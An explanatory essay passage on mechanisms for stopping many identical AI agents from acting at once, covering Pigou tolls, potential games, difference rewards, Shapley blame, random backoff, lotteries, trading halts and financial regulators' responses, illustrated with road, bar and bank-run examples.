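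Pigou's remedy is a toll equal to the externality, which on any road is the number of drivers multiplied by the delay that one more driver causes each of them. On the narrow road this is x, in hours of a driver's time. A driver then compares x + x on the narrow road with 1 on the wide one, and is indifferent when x = ½. *Toll Caps in Privatized Road Networks* (2018) credits Beckmann and colleagues with introducing such tolls for road networks, and cites Dafermos and Sparrow among those who showed that the tolls make the selfish traffic pattern the best one. A city can set the toll without knowing why people are driving, as long as it knows how many cars are on each road and how much one more car slows the rest.

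A flat toll can have the same effect until conditions change. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) defines Pigou's toll by its value at the best traffic pattern, assuming a fixed number of drivers. For the narrow road, that is half an hour's worth of money per trip, which also splits the drivers evenly. If roadworks lengthen the trip on the wide road to an hour and a half, all the drivers take the narrow road under the flat toll, and each trip takes an hour. With a toll of x, a quarter of them stay on the wide road and the average trip takes about 56 minutes.

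The flat toll also relies on congestion to deter surplus drivers. Bank runs have no similar deterrent, and in Diamond and Dybvig's model a flat fee prevents runs only by removing the benefit of having a bank.

Drivers may not welcome the toll, because the whole gain goes to the city. Those on the narrow road now drive for half an hour and pay a toll worth half an hour of their time, so they are exactly as well off as before, as are those on the wide road. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2007) makes the same point about tolls that the authorities do not return to road users. This is easier with software agents, because a developer can subtract the toll from the training reward without anyone paying money.

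Steeper delays make the toll both more useful and harder to set. When travel times rise linearly with traffic, selfish driving makes the average trip at most a third longer than in the best pattern, but *When is selfish routing bad?* reports no such limit for steeper curves. Suppose the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours when a fraction x of drivers use it, and the other road always takes an hour. The narrow road then has little delay until most drivers are on it. Selfish drivers still all use it and take an hour. In the best pattern, 79% of them use it and the average trip takes 17 minutes.

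The right toll there is worth about 55 minutes. But the formula gives 17 minutes if 70% of drivers use the road, 64 at 80% and 209 at 90%, so a small error in the traffic count leads to a large error in the toll.

### What selfish agents minimize

In a potential game, agents with separate incentives in effect work towards one shared goal. Such a game has a single function, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as an agent's own cost whenever that agent alone changes its action. Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that games in which agents share congested resources always have a potential, and Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the general theory in 1996.

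With ten drivers on Pigou's roads, the narrow road takes k/10 hours when k of them use it. If those k drivers join it one at a time, the first faces a travel time of 0.1 hours, the second 0.2 and so on. The potential is the sum of these times plus one hour for each driver on the wide road.

| Drivers on the narrow road | Potential without a toll | Total travel time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
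| 5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 10.0 |

Every driver who switches roads to save time lowers the potential, so selfish drivers end up where the potential (the middle column) is lowest, with nine or ten of them on the narrow road. Together they minimize the potential rather than total travel time, which is close to its worst at that point.

A toll could charge each driver on the narrow road for the delay she causes the others, which is (k − 1)/10 hours. The kth driver to arrive would then face a total cost of k/10 + (k − 1)/10, which equals the amount she adds to total travel time. With this toll, the potential is the total travel time, and drivers who switch roads selfishly end up with five on each road.

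If agents switch one at a time and only when they gain, each switch lowers the potential, so they eventually reach an equilibrium. This result has two limits that matter for copies of one model. The potential can have several local minima, and agents that switch one at a time can get stuck in one that is higher than others. And if many agents switch at the same moment, the potential can rise even though each of them expected to gain.

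### Copies that react to the same price

Suppose a city posts a toll for the narrow road each morning, equal to the previous day's x, and all the drivers are copies of one assistant that expects yesterday's traffic to repeat. If 60% took the narrow road yesterday, its expected travel time plus toll is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 hours today, so every copy takes the wide road. The next day the toll is zero and the copies expect the narrow road to be empty, so they all take it. The day after that, its expected travel time plus toll is 2 hours, so they all switch back. Each trip takes an hour every day, as it would without the toll.

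The language-model drivers that Ezaki and colleagues tested switched back and forth between roads in much this way when their only information was their own past trips. A toll based on yesterday's traffic would have given them another shared signal.

Arthur's bar problem has the same difficulty if the bar sets its prices based on what its customers do. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) describes a cycle in which the bar offers a discount after a quiet week, too many people come, they have a bad evening and stay away, and the bar offers another discount. Whether the cycle dies out may depend on how fast each side adapts, but the paper contains no experiments or convergence proofs.

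A follow-up, *AI-Farol* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026), simulated the idea. It gave ten customers one of four methods for deciding whether to come, and paired them with four kinds of bar. One bar always charged 10, while another learned its prices by trial and error, aiming for long-run profit. The table shows results after 1,000 rounds, averaged over ten runs. The total benefit is the customers' enjoyment minus the bar's running costs. It excludes prices because they only move money from customers to the bar.

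| How customers decide | Attendance, fixed price | Attendance, learning bar | Total benefit, fixed price | Total benefit, learning bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of recent visits | 5.74 | 5.71 | 34.1 | 33.6 |
| Updating beliefs about other customers | 2.42 | 4.87 | 13.1 | 40.1 |
| Trial and error | 0.42 | 4.50 | 0.3 | 28.0 |
| Shifting towards rules that would have paid best | 0.10 | 8.56 | −0.3 | 42.1 |

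Customers who learned from crowding and price almost stopped coming to the bar with the fixed price, and the bar that learned what price to charge brought them back. This is encouraging for adaptive prices, but a well-chosen fixed price might have done nearly as well. The only fixed price in the comparison was 10, and the learning bar charged less than that in every pairing. A third bar, which forecast demand from past attendance, settled on a price of about 2.3 in nearly every run with the belief-updating customers, for a total benefit of 41.5.

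The pairing in the last row of the table also showed signs that price and attendance kept reacting to each other without settling. The spread in attendance across runs, relative to its average, nearly tripled between 10 and 1,000 rounds, whereas for most pairings separate runs became more alike or stayed equally alike as they got longer. Polenakis and colleagues recorded only averages for each run, so they could not check whether attendance was swinging from round to round.

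The bar's goal also mattered, because a price-setter that wants revenue has no particular reason to charge Pigou's toll. In the same pairing, profit rose from 36 at 100 rounds to 49 at 1,000, while the total benefit fell from 46.8 to 42.1, probably because the bar was now attracting more people than could enjoy themselves. A price-setter can also mistake random variation in attendance for a change in demand, which is apparently why the forecasting bar kept changing its price for customers who hardly responded to price.

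### Charging for the difference one agent makes

Pigou's formula needs a road, or something like it, on which harm rises gradually with numbers. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, worked on a more general version that applies to any joint cost. In terms of harm, it charges each agent

joint cost with everyone − joint cost with everyone except that agent.

Researchers call this a difference reward when it measures benefits. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) calls it the "wonderful life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

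The subtracted term does not depend on the agent's action, so if she changes her action, her charge changes by exactly as much as the joint cost. This makes the joint cost a potential for the game. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* states the general result that subtracting any term with this property keeps an agent's incentive aligned with the joint cost. For Pigou's ten drivers, the charge is the driver's own travel time plus the toll.

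Assigning every agent the full joint cost would also align incentives. But in a large group, an agent that tries something new can hardly tell whether the total changed because of its own action or everyone else's. Subtracting what the total would be without that agent removes most of this noise.

Wolpert and colleagues tested this on a version of the bar problem with 168 agents, each choosing one of seven nights a week. A night with y visitors was worth y × e^(−y/6), which is highest at six visitors and falls towards zero as many more come. The agents learned from their rewards, and the researchers compared three ways of rewarding them.

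| Reward for each agent | Total value in a typical run after 2,000 weeks |
|---|---|
| Equal share of the value of its night | 3.25 |
| Value of all seven nights | 6.01 |
| Difference reward | 13.05 |

With equal shares, the agents spread themselves evenly over the week, about 24 a night, and every night was overcrowded. With difference rewards, six agents went on each of six nights and the other 132 all went on the seventh. This gives the highest possible total value for the week, even though the seventh night was badly overcrowded. Agents rewarded with the value of the whole week reached the same total, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long.

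Difference rewards also needed less information. The other six nights cancel out in the subtraction, so an agent had to know only how many people came on its own night and how attendance affects that night's value. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) applies the same rewards to routers that pass data through a network. It also warns that a change that helps the whole system may still reduce other agents' own rewards.

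### A run in which nobody makes a difference

Suppose a bank has 100 depositors and fails if more than 20 withdraw on the same day. Its failure costs its borrowers and employees $1 million. One day all 100 withdraw.

Each depositor's difference charge is the loss with 100 withdrawals minus the loss with 99. The bank fails either way, so each charge is $1 million − $1 million = 0, and the depositors pay nothing in total for the $1 million loss they cause together.

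On a calm day with 20 withdrawals, the next depositor would face the full $1 million charge, which would stop her if she knew how many others were withdrawing. But a depositor who expects a run knows that her own withdrawal will make no difference, so the charge doesn't deter her from joining it.

Wolpert and colleagues claim that aligned incentives rule out a tragedy of the commons, in which agents pursuing their own rewards ruin the total for all of them. The bank is a counterexample because their definition of alignment covers only changes by one agent at a time, as they point out. Wolpert (2003) states the result more carefully in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*: at an equilibrium of aligned agents, no single agent can improve the total by changing its action, but several agents changing together might. If 80 of the 100 depositors changed their minds together, they would save the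 bank.

Uncertainty about the tipping point helps a little. Suppose the bank is equally likely to fail at any number of withdrawals from 11 to 30. Each withdrawal in that range raises the chance of failure by 5 percentage points, so its expected difference charge is $50,000. Depositors would get a warning well before the bank was certain to fail. But the charge drops to zero again after the 30th withdrawal.

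### Dividing the loss among the crowd

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides the whole loss among the agents. The calculation goes through every possible order in which the depositors could withdraw, and in each order charges the loss to the depositor whose withdrawal makes the bank fail. A depositor's Shapley share is her average charge over all these orders. With 100 identical depositors, each makes the twenty-first withdrawal, the one that causes the failure, in one of every hundred orders, so each owes $10,000.

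| Withdrawals | Loss | Difference charge per withdrawal | Shapley share per withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $47,619 |
| 22 | $1,000,000 | 0 | $45,455 |
| 60 | $1,000,000 | 0 | $16,667 |
| 100 | $1,000,000 | 0 | $10,000 |

The shares always add up to the loss, and they give a depositor in a full run some reason not to withdraw, but that reason may be too weak. If she would lose $15,000 by keeping her money in a failing bank, she will withdraw and pay her $10,000 share, and so will everyone else. The share is also smallest when everyone withdraws.

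Shapley shares can also do badly where difference rewards do well. In the seven-night bar problem, the agents are interchangeable and the nights do not affect one another, so the Shapley share is an equal share of a night's value. That reward left every night overcrowded. Shares that add up to the right total are useful for dividing it, but they do not generally align an agent's interest with the group's.

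These cost functions can also be hard to compute. A group of 100 different agents has about 10³⁰ possible subgroups, and the exact Shapley value depends on the loss that each subgroup would cause. This problem doesn't arise for copies of one model in identical positions, because the loss from a subgroup then depends only on its size.

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a method that needs less computation, for robots whose actions cause harm only in combination. For example, warehouse robots carrying large shelves can block a narrow corridor that human workers need. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty for the robots' current plans and divides it into individual penalties. The robots then plan again, still giving priority to their own tasks.

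To divide the penalty, the monitor calculates how much each robot could have reduced it by acting differently while the others kept to their plans. It adds the largest possible penalty, so that no robot's blame score is negative, and halves the sum. It then splits the penalty in proportion to these scores. Suppose two robots block a corridor and incur the maximum penalty of 10. One could have kept the corridor open by carrying a small shelf, so its score is (10 + 10)/2 = 10. The other had only large shelves to carry and couldn't have reduced the penalty, so its score is (10 + 0)/2 = 5. The first robot therefore gets two thirds of the penalty.

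The researchers tested the method in simulations of the warehouse, a kitchen, and a seabed where robots collecting chemical samples could damage coral. It reduced side effects more than the alternatives did, even when only half the robots changed their plans. With 100 robots, the calculation took about 4 minutes for the seabed, 12 for the warehouse, and 205 for the kitchen.

They also tested two real wheeled robots on a map where some harm was unavoidable. The robots were in harmful states 40.33% of the time when they ignored side effects and 38.86% with a modified difference reward, which is no detectable improvement. A version of the new method that also learned from hypothetical situations reduced this to 10.33%.

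None of these tests included a tipping point. The penalty grew with the logarithm of the number of robots, so an eleventh robot in a blocked corridor added almost nothing. In the bank example, the blame formula would fail to distinguish depositors who joined the run from those who didn't. If 60 of the 100 depositors withdraw, none of the 100 could have saved the bank alone, so all of them would get the same score and the same $10,000 of blame.

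Putting the task first would also be wrong for a bank, because an assistant that put its client's savings first would still withdraw them. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) say that an earlier method with the same priority does not suit safety-critical harm.

### A cost on the shared rule

All these charges compare what happened with what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. For copies of one program, that is an odd comparison. If a developer changes the rule that the savings assistant follows, every copy changes, so the relevant alternative to 100 withdrawals is not 99 but none. A policy-level cost makes this comparison directly. It assigns to a rule

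the expected joint cost if all n copies follow it, given what everyone else does.

The rule "withdraw when the news about the bank is alarming" costs the full $1 million on a day of alarming news. The whole amount counts against each copy, even though the other 99 would have broken the bank anyway.

Suppose an assistant could follow one of two rules. Under the first, it withdraws when its client buys a house, which each client does in one week out of 200. Under the second, it withdraws when an alarming report about the bank appears, which also happens in one week out of 200. Clients buy houses at different times, so the chance that 21 of the 100 buy in the same week is practically zero. The report reaches all the copies at once, so the second rule breaks the bank in one week out of 200, at an expected cost of $5,000 a week. A cost attached only to the withdrawal itself, however large, could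 not distinguish the two rules, because both lead to withdrawals equally often.

The same test shows the problem with the city's toll, which is based on yesterday's traffic. A single driver does well by taking whichever road was cheaper yesterday, but if everyone does this, the average trip takes an hour, which is no better than with no toll.

A developer needs three numbers to calculate a policy-level cost, and may not have any of them. Suppose the assistant's rule is to withdraw with 30% probability after alarming news, with each copy choosing independently. If all 100 depositors use the assistant, the bank fails 98% of the time.

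- If only 50 use it, and 4% of the other depositors withdraw, the bank fails 16% of the time.
- If those other 50 are more nervous and 20% of them withdraw, it fails 85% of the time.
- If all 100 use the assistant but the bank can in fact pay 35 of them, it fails 12% of the time.

The number of copies is the easiest of these for a company to find out, at least for its own assistant. It will know less about its rivals' assistants, which may well respond to the same news in the same way, since models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. If ten companies each check their own rule and assume the other depositors are people who rarely withdraw, all ten rules could pass and the bank could still fail.

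The limits of the system are even harder to estimate. Investors who bought portfolio insurance before the October 1987 crash badly overestimated how many buyers they would find. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to describe an open environment perfectly, and warn that design decisions that look harmless in early tests may have serious effects once a system is widely used.

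Taylor's bound would compare the copies with a world in which everyone followed one randomly chosen person's rule. Nobody has observed such a world, so the bound does not fill the gap.

The bank can safely pay 20 depositors, so the best rule might let exactly 20 of the 100 copies withdraw. Even a developer who knew all three numbers couldn't achieve this if the copies all read the same news and applied the same fixed rule to it. Either all of them would withdraw or none would, because nothing would distinguish the 20 that should withdraw from the rest.

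## Ways to stop identical agents from acting at once

A developer could keep identical copies of an assistant from all withdrawing at once by making them act at different times, draw lots or see different information. An exchange or a government could also change the rules for everyone, as deposit insurance does. None of these measures charges agents for acting. Spreading out agents' actions works well when crowding causes the harm, as on a road, but badly when everyone gains by going first, as in a bank run.

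### The internet's congestion collapse

In October 1986, the connection between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, which are 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) traced this and later collapses to how computers reacted to delay.

Computers on the internet send data in small packets, and the receiver confirms each one. If no confirmation arrives in time, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again. This causes no trouble when one computer does it. But on a busy network many of these packets are late rather than lost, and if thousands of computers resend them, the network gets busier and delays more packets. In one transfer that Jacobson recorded, only 35% of the available capacity carried useful data. Repeats wasted the rest, and the computer sent some of the data five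 times.

Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels changed senders' software to measure how much delivery times varied, so that it rarely mistook a late packet for a lost one. The software also waited longer after each failed attempt before resending. A sender that lost a packet halved the amount of data it allowed in transit, then raised it again by only about one packet per round trip. New transfers began with a single packet instead of a burst. On one test link, this change alone raised the useful speed from 7 to 16 kilobytes per second.

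None of these changes involves randomness, and every computer can run the same code. Identical behaviour stopped being dangerous once the shared rule made every computer send less when the network was congested. Portfolio insurance did the opposite in 1987, because its rule was to sell more as prices fell. Reversing a shared reaction can work better than making agents different, but only if nearly everyone complies. A sender that never slowed down would take capacity from those that did, and an assistant that left its client's savings in a failing bank would lose them.

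### Random backoff

Engineers also use random delays to separate machines that would otherwise keep colliding. Metcalfe and Boggs (1976), in *Ethernet*, described the method for 100 computers that shared one cable at Xerox. Two computers that transmit at the same moment garble each other's messages. To avoid this, each computer follows four steps:

1. It waits until the cable is silent and starts to transmit.
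2. If it detects interference, it stops and briefly jams the cable so that the others notice too.
3. It waits for a random time.
4. It tries again, and after each further collision it doubles the average length of the wait.

Suppose transmissions from two computers collide, and each computer retries in one of the next two time slots, chosen at random. The pair collides again with probability 1/2. If that happens, each computer picks from four slots, and the probability of another collision is 1/4. If that retry also fails, each picks from eight slots, and the probability is 1/8. The chance that all three retries fail is 1/64. If both computers had waited for the same fixed time, they would have collided on every retry.

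The doubling matters in larger crowds. If Q computers are waiting and each transmits in a given slot with probability 1/Q, the chance that exactly one does so is

(1 − 1/Q)^(Q − 1)

This chance is 50% for two computers and 37% for a hundred, so on average one of them gets through within three slots. If all hundred transmitted with probability 1/2, almost every slot would have a collision. No computer knows how many others are waiting, but each collision is a sign that there are more than it had allowed for. Backoff therefore doesn't need to know the number of agents in advance, unlike a policy-level cost.

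Computers sharing a cable can learn from repeated collisions how many others are trying to send, because each collision wastes only about 16 millionths of a second. Depositors can't use this method to learn how many others will withdraw, because the bank would have to fail several times.

Starting agents at different times is not enough either. In *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, Floyd and Jacobson (1994) studied routers, the machines that direct internet traffic and send one another regular updates. At Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in 1988, each router sent an update every 120 seconds, and within hours of a restart they were all sending at the same moment. In Floyd and Jacobson's model, a router that receives a message while preparing its own deals with both before it resets its timer. Two routers that happen to overlap therefore reset their timers together and keep sending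 at the same time.

Adding one router could abruptly turn completely scattered messages into completely synchronized ones, so the problem would not have appeared in a test with one router fewer. Preventing synchronization took more randomness than one might expect, since routers that needed 0.3 seconds to process an update had to vary their timing by at least a full second.

Some companies still leave out randomized backoff. In June 2025, a faulty update crashed part of Google's cloud service, and engineers had a fix ready within 40 minutes. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, the restarting systems then overloaded the infrastructure they depended on because they lacked this precaution. Google called this a "herd effect", and it took another two hours and 40 minutes to clear.

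### Ten minutes for electric cars

British law requires electric-car chargers to wait for a random time before they start charging or change their rate. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) came into force in England, Wales and Scotland on 30 June 2022. Under regulation 11, the delay lasts up to 600 seconds and is chosen afresh each time, to the nearest second. Chargers must also be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be adjusted remotely. The owner can cancel the delay, and it does not apply when the charger has already had an equivalent random delay or is providing a service in which it responds to the needs of the grid.

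The regulations define weekday peak hours as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. Many chargers set to avoid them would start at exactly 10 p.m. If 10,000 cars each draw 7 kilowatts, demand jumps by 70 megawatts in one second. With the random delay, about 17 cars start each second and demand climbs over ten minutes. It still rises by 70 megawatts, so the delay doesn't help a grid that cannot supply that much.

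Random delays suit congestion, where an agent that waits usually finds more room. They can also help with feedback trading if buyers arrive in the meantime, and spreading trades over five days reduced losses in Kohli's simulated market. They are less suited to bank runs. A ten-minute delay would not help a bank that needs weeks to sell its assets, and a depositor who is assigned a long delay may find the money gone. She would want an assistant that cancels the delay, and the owner of a charger may want the same.

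Delays can make herding worse, because agents that act later can copy those that acted earlier, as the wheat farmers did.

### Drawing lots

A quantilizer already behaves somewhat randomly, since it samples from the best of the actions people take. This should ease congestion, although that is a deduction from how quantilizers work, not an experimental finding.

Suppose 1,000 commuters normally spread evenly over ten routes, and each route can carry 160 cars without delay. If copies of a maximizer replace the commuters and share a forecast, all 1,000 take the route that looks best. Quantilizers with q = 0.8 each pick at random from the best eight routes, which puts about 125 cars on each. With q = 0.5, they pick from only the best five, which puts about 200 cars on each and exceeds the routes' capacity. In general, the expected number of quantilizers on a route is at most 1/q times the number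 of people who used to take it, so they are safe if every route can carry that many cars.

The same arithmetic applies to a bank with 1,000 depositors that can pay 100 of them in a day. If 4% of people withdraw, quantilizers with q = 0.5 withdraw at most 8% of the time. At that rate, about 80 depositors withdraw, and the bank runs out of cash on roughly one such day in a hundred. With q = 0.05, four fifths of the sampled actions are withdrawals, so about 800 depositors withdraw and the bank fails regardless of which ones the random draws select.

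Each copy also needs its own random numbers. Sampling does not correct a mistake that all the copies share. If every copy ranks the routes using the same faulty traffic report, sampling spreads them over the wrong routes.

A lottery can be more precise than independent draws. To let 20 of 100 copies of an agent withdraw money from a bank, a developer could randomly give each copy a different number from 1 to 100 and let only those with numbers 1 to 20 withdraw. If each copy instead withdrew with probability 20%, more than 20 would withdraw 44% of the time. Lowering the probability to about 12% would bring that risk below 1% and usually leave some of the bank's capacity unused. But a lottery needs somebody to hand out the numbers, and the 80 clients who lose must accept the result.

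### Who sees whom

Agents need to see one another to herd, so an operator might limit what they see. Ilami and Heydari (2026) tested this in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* with ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small language model. The copies played six games of 20 rounds each and could not send messages. By default, each agent saw only its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result. After the first round, the researchers added between 0 and 90 links. Each link let one agent see another's past actions, so with 90 links every agent could see the past actions of all the others.

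Each version was run 12 times, and the group's payoffs were added up, with earlier rounds counting slightly more. The table compares the results with no links to those with all 90.

| Game | Effect of showing everyone's actions |
|---|---|
| Trying an unknown option that may pay more | payoff up 11% |
| Guessing numbers that must add up to a hidden total | average miss down 34% |
| Hunting a stag, which succeeds only if all ten take part | no clear effect |
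| Giving to a shared pool | payoff down 41% |
| Giving to a project that pays only above a threshold | payoff down 23% |
| Going to a bar that is unpleasant when seven or more attend | payoff down 35% |

In the shared-pool game, each token that an agent gave returned half a token to the giver and five to the group. Agents that saw low contributions lowered their own. Ilami and Heydari conclude that showing agents more helps when the individually attractive choice is also good for the group, and hurts when it is not. This fits their results, but there were only six games, and with three on each side, even a perfect split gives only p = 0.05. The effect was also uneven. In the threshold game, payoffs fell until about 40 links, had almost fully recovered by 70, and were lowest at 90.

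The explanation is less convincing for the bar game, which is the game closest to congestion. Agents tended to do the opposite of what the agents they could see had done, rather than copy them. They reacted even more strongly to the earlier choices of agents they could not see, presumably because everyone learned the total attendance. That announcement could synchronize their choices even without links between them.

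The arrangement of links also mattered in the three games where seeing more did harm. With 40 links, payoffs were lowest when the agents were split into two tightly linked groups joined by a narrow bridge. They were 13% to 33% lower than in the best arrangement, where a few agents had many links. Ilami and Heydari suggest that bad behaviour became entrenched within each group, but they could not isolate the cause because the four arrangements they compared differed in several ways at once.

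Limiting what agents see can weaken herding, and it may slow a bank run that spreads through depositors' posts. It does not reduce common response, but varying the message can help with that, as when Ezaki and colleagues warned only some of the drivers. However, in the first two games in the table, agents that saw nothing of one another did worse.

### Trading halts

A trading halt stops all buying and selling when a price has moved too far. It interrupts the loop in which each sale lowers the price and triggers the next, and it gives bargain hunters time to notice that shares are cheap.

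The presidential task force on the 1987 crash recommended trading halts, and American exchanges introduced them in 1988. At first, a 250-point fall in the Dow Jones index stopped trading for an hour and a 400-point fall for two hours. After the flash crash of 2010, regulators added pauses for individual shares. Under the later version of these rules, a share may trade only within a band around its recent average price, and if it stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. For the whole market, a 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 index now stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the day, and a 20% fall closes the market until the next day. A 7% fall halted trading on four days in March 2020.

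Whether a halt works depends on what happens during it. The five-second pause in May 2010 was enough to steady the futures price. The weekend before 19 October 1987 was in effect a two-day halt, but it did not help. The portfolio insurers still had billions of dollars of shares to sell and their models had not changed, so they sold on Monday. Identical programs that wait out a halt and then apply the same rule to the same price will carry on where they stopped. Giving the programs different settings, as Kohli did, addresses this more directly.

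A halt can also speed up the selling it is meant to stop. An investor who expects trading to stop after a 7% fall has a reason to sell at 6%, because she may not get another chance. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described this "magnet effect" in a theoretical paper in 1994. Near the limit, each investor has more reason to sell when others are selling, much like depositors at a bank that is about to close.

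In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, shares reached the first limit within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, they reached the second within minutes, and the authorities suspended the rule that night. The limits were so close together that investors had good reason to sell quickly after the first halt, before the market closed. Still, prices might have fallen that day anyway, and a review of the March 2020 halts in the United States found little sign of a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as prices approach a limit. The danger is probably greater with copies of one trading agent, which would all sell at the same distance from the limit.

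### What financial authorities have done

Financial authorities have so far responded mostly with warnings and plans. In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund advised that regulators and exchanges should review trading halts and margin rules in light of AI-driven trading. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed market correlations among the risks of AI in 2024. In its October 2025 report on monitoring AI in finance, it described authorities' efforts as still at an early stage.

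*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes two British proposals. In 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended stress tests designed for AI by the end of the year. The Mills Review, carried out for the Financial Conduct Authority, recommended that the regulator build its own AI agents to supervise firms. These agents would look for patterns across the industry that no single firm could see, such as the effects of a change in a model that many firms share.

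The British government can also designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the financial system. Reed and colleagues expect major AI providers to be candidates. A designated company must assess its resilience every year, test scenarios and rehearse its incident response. These requirements are useful against outages, but the regime as Reed and colleagues describe it does not clearly cover a model that advises every client to sell while running perfectly, because the service has not failed or been disrupted.

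Reed and colleagues warn that agents from different firms may converge on similar strategies without collusion, but they are wrong that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional. The portfolio insurers of 1987 did not plan to sell together, and neither do most depositors in a bank run plan to withdraw together. This mistake makes human behaviour look like a safer standard than it is. Their general test for AI decisions is that a system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Many copies of a savings assistant could pass that test on every decision and together still break a bank. Their separate proposal to supervise the whole system in real time addresses this risk better.

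### Testing a population

Testing one copy of a model can show how often it withdraws, but not whether other copies withdraw in the same week. A developer can check for this common response without a complicated simulation by giving the model the news from many different weeks, sampling its decision many times for each week, and comparing the withdrawal rates. If the average rate is 4% because nearly every sample withdraws in a few of the weeks tested, the copies are dangerous together, even though they never interact.

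The number of different weeks tested matters more than the number of samples. If one week in a hundred contains news that triggers the copies, a test on 100 randomly chosen weeks has a 37% chance of including no such week, and a test on 300 has a 5% chance.

Testing for herding, runs and feedback trading requires copies that interact, because each agent changes what the next one sees. In Ilami and Heydari's shared-pool game, for example, contributions dropped only when agents could watch one another. Such a test should also vary the number of copies and their share of the population, because a test with a modest number may miss harm that a few more would cause. Ezaki and colleagues found no rise in average travel time until agents made up more than half of the drivers. Similarly, a single extra router could synchronize a network.

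The other participants have to be realistic too. In Kohli's market, the danger depended heavily on whether ordinary traders kept buying under stress, and a developer can only guess whether they would. A company can also test its own assistant but not its rivals'. A supervisor could run them all together if the companies gave it access, but it would probably need their help as well, because Reed and colleagues think few people outside the major AI providers have the expertise to analyse such risks.
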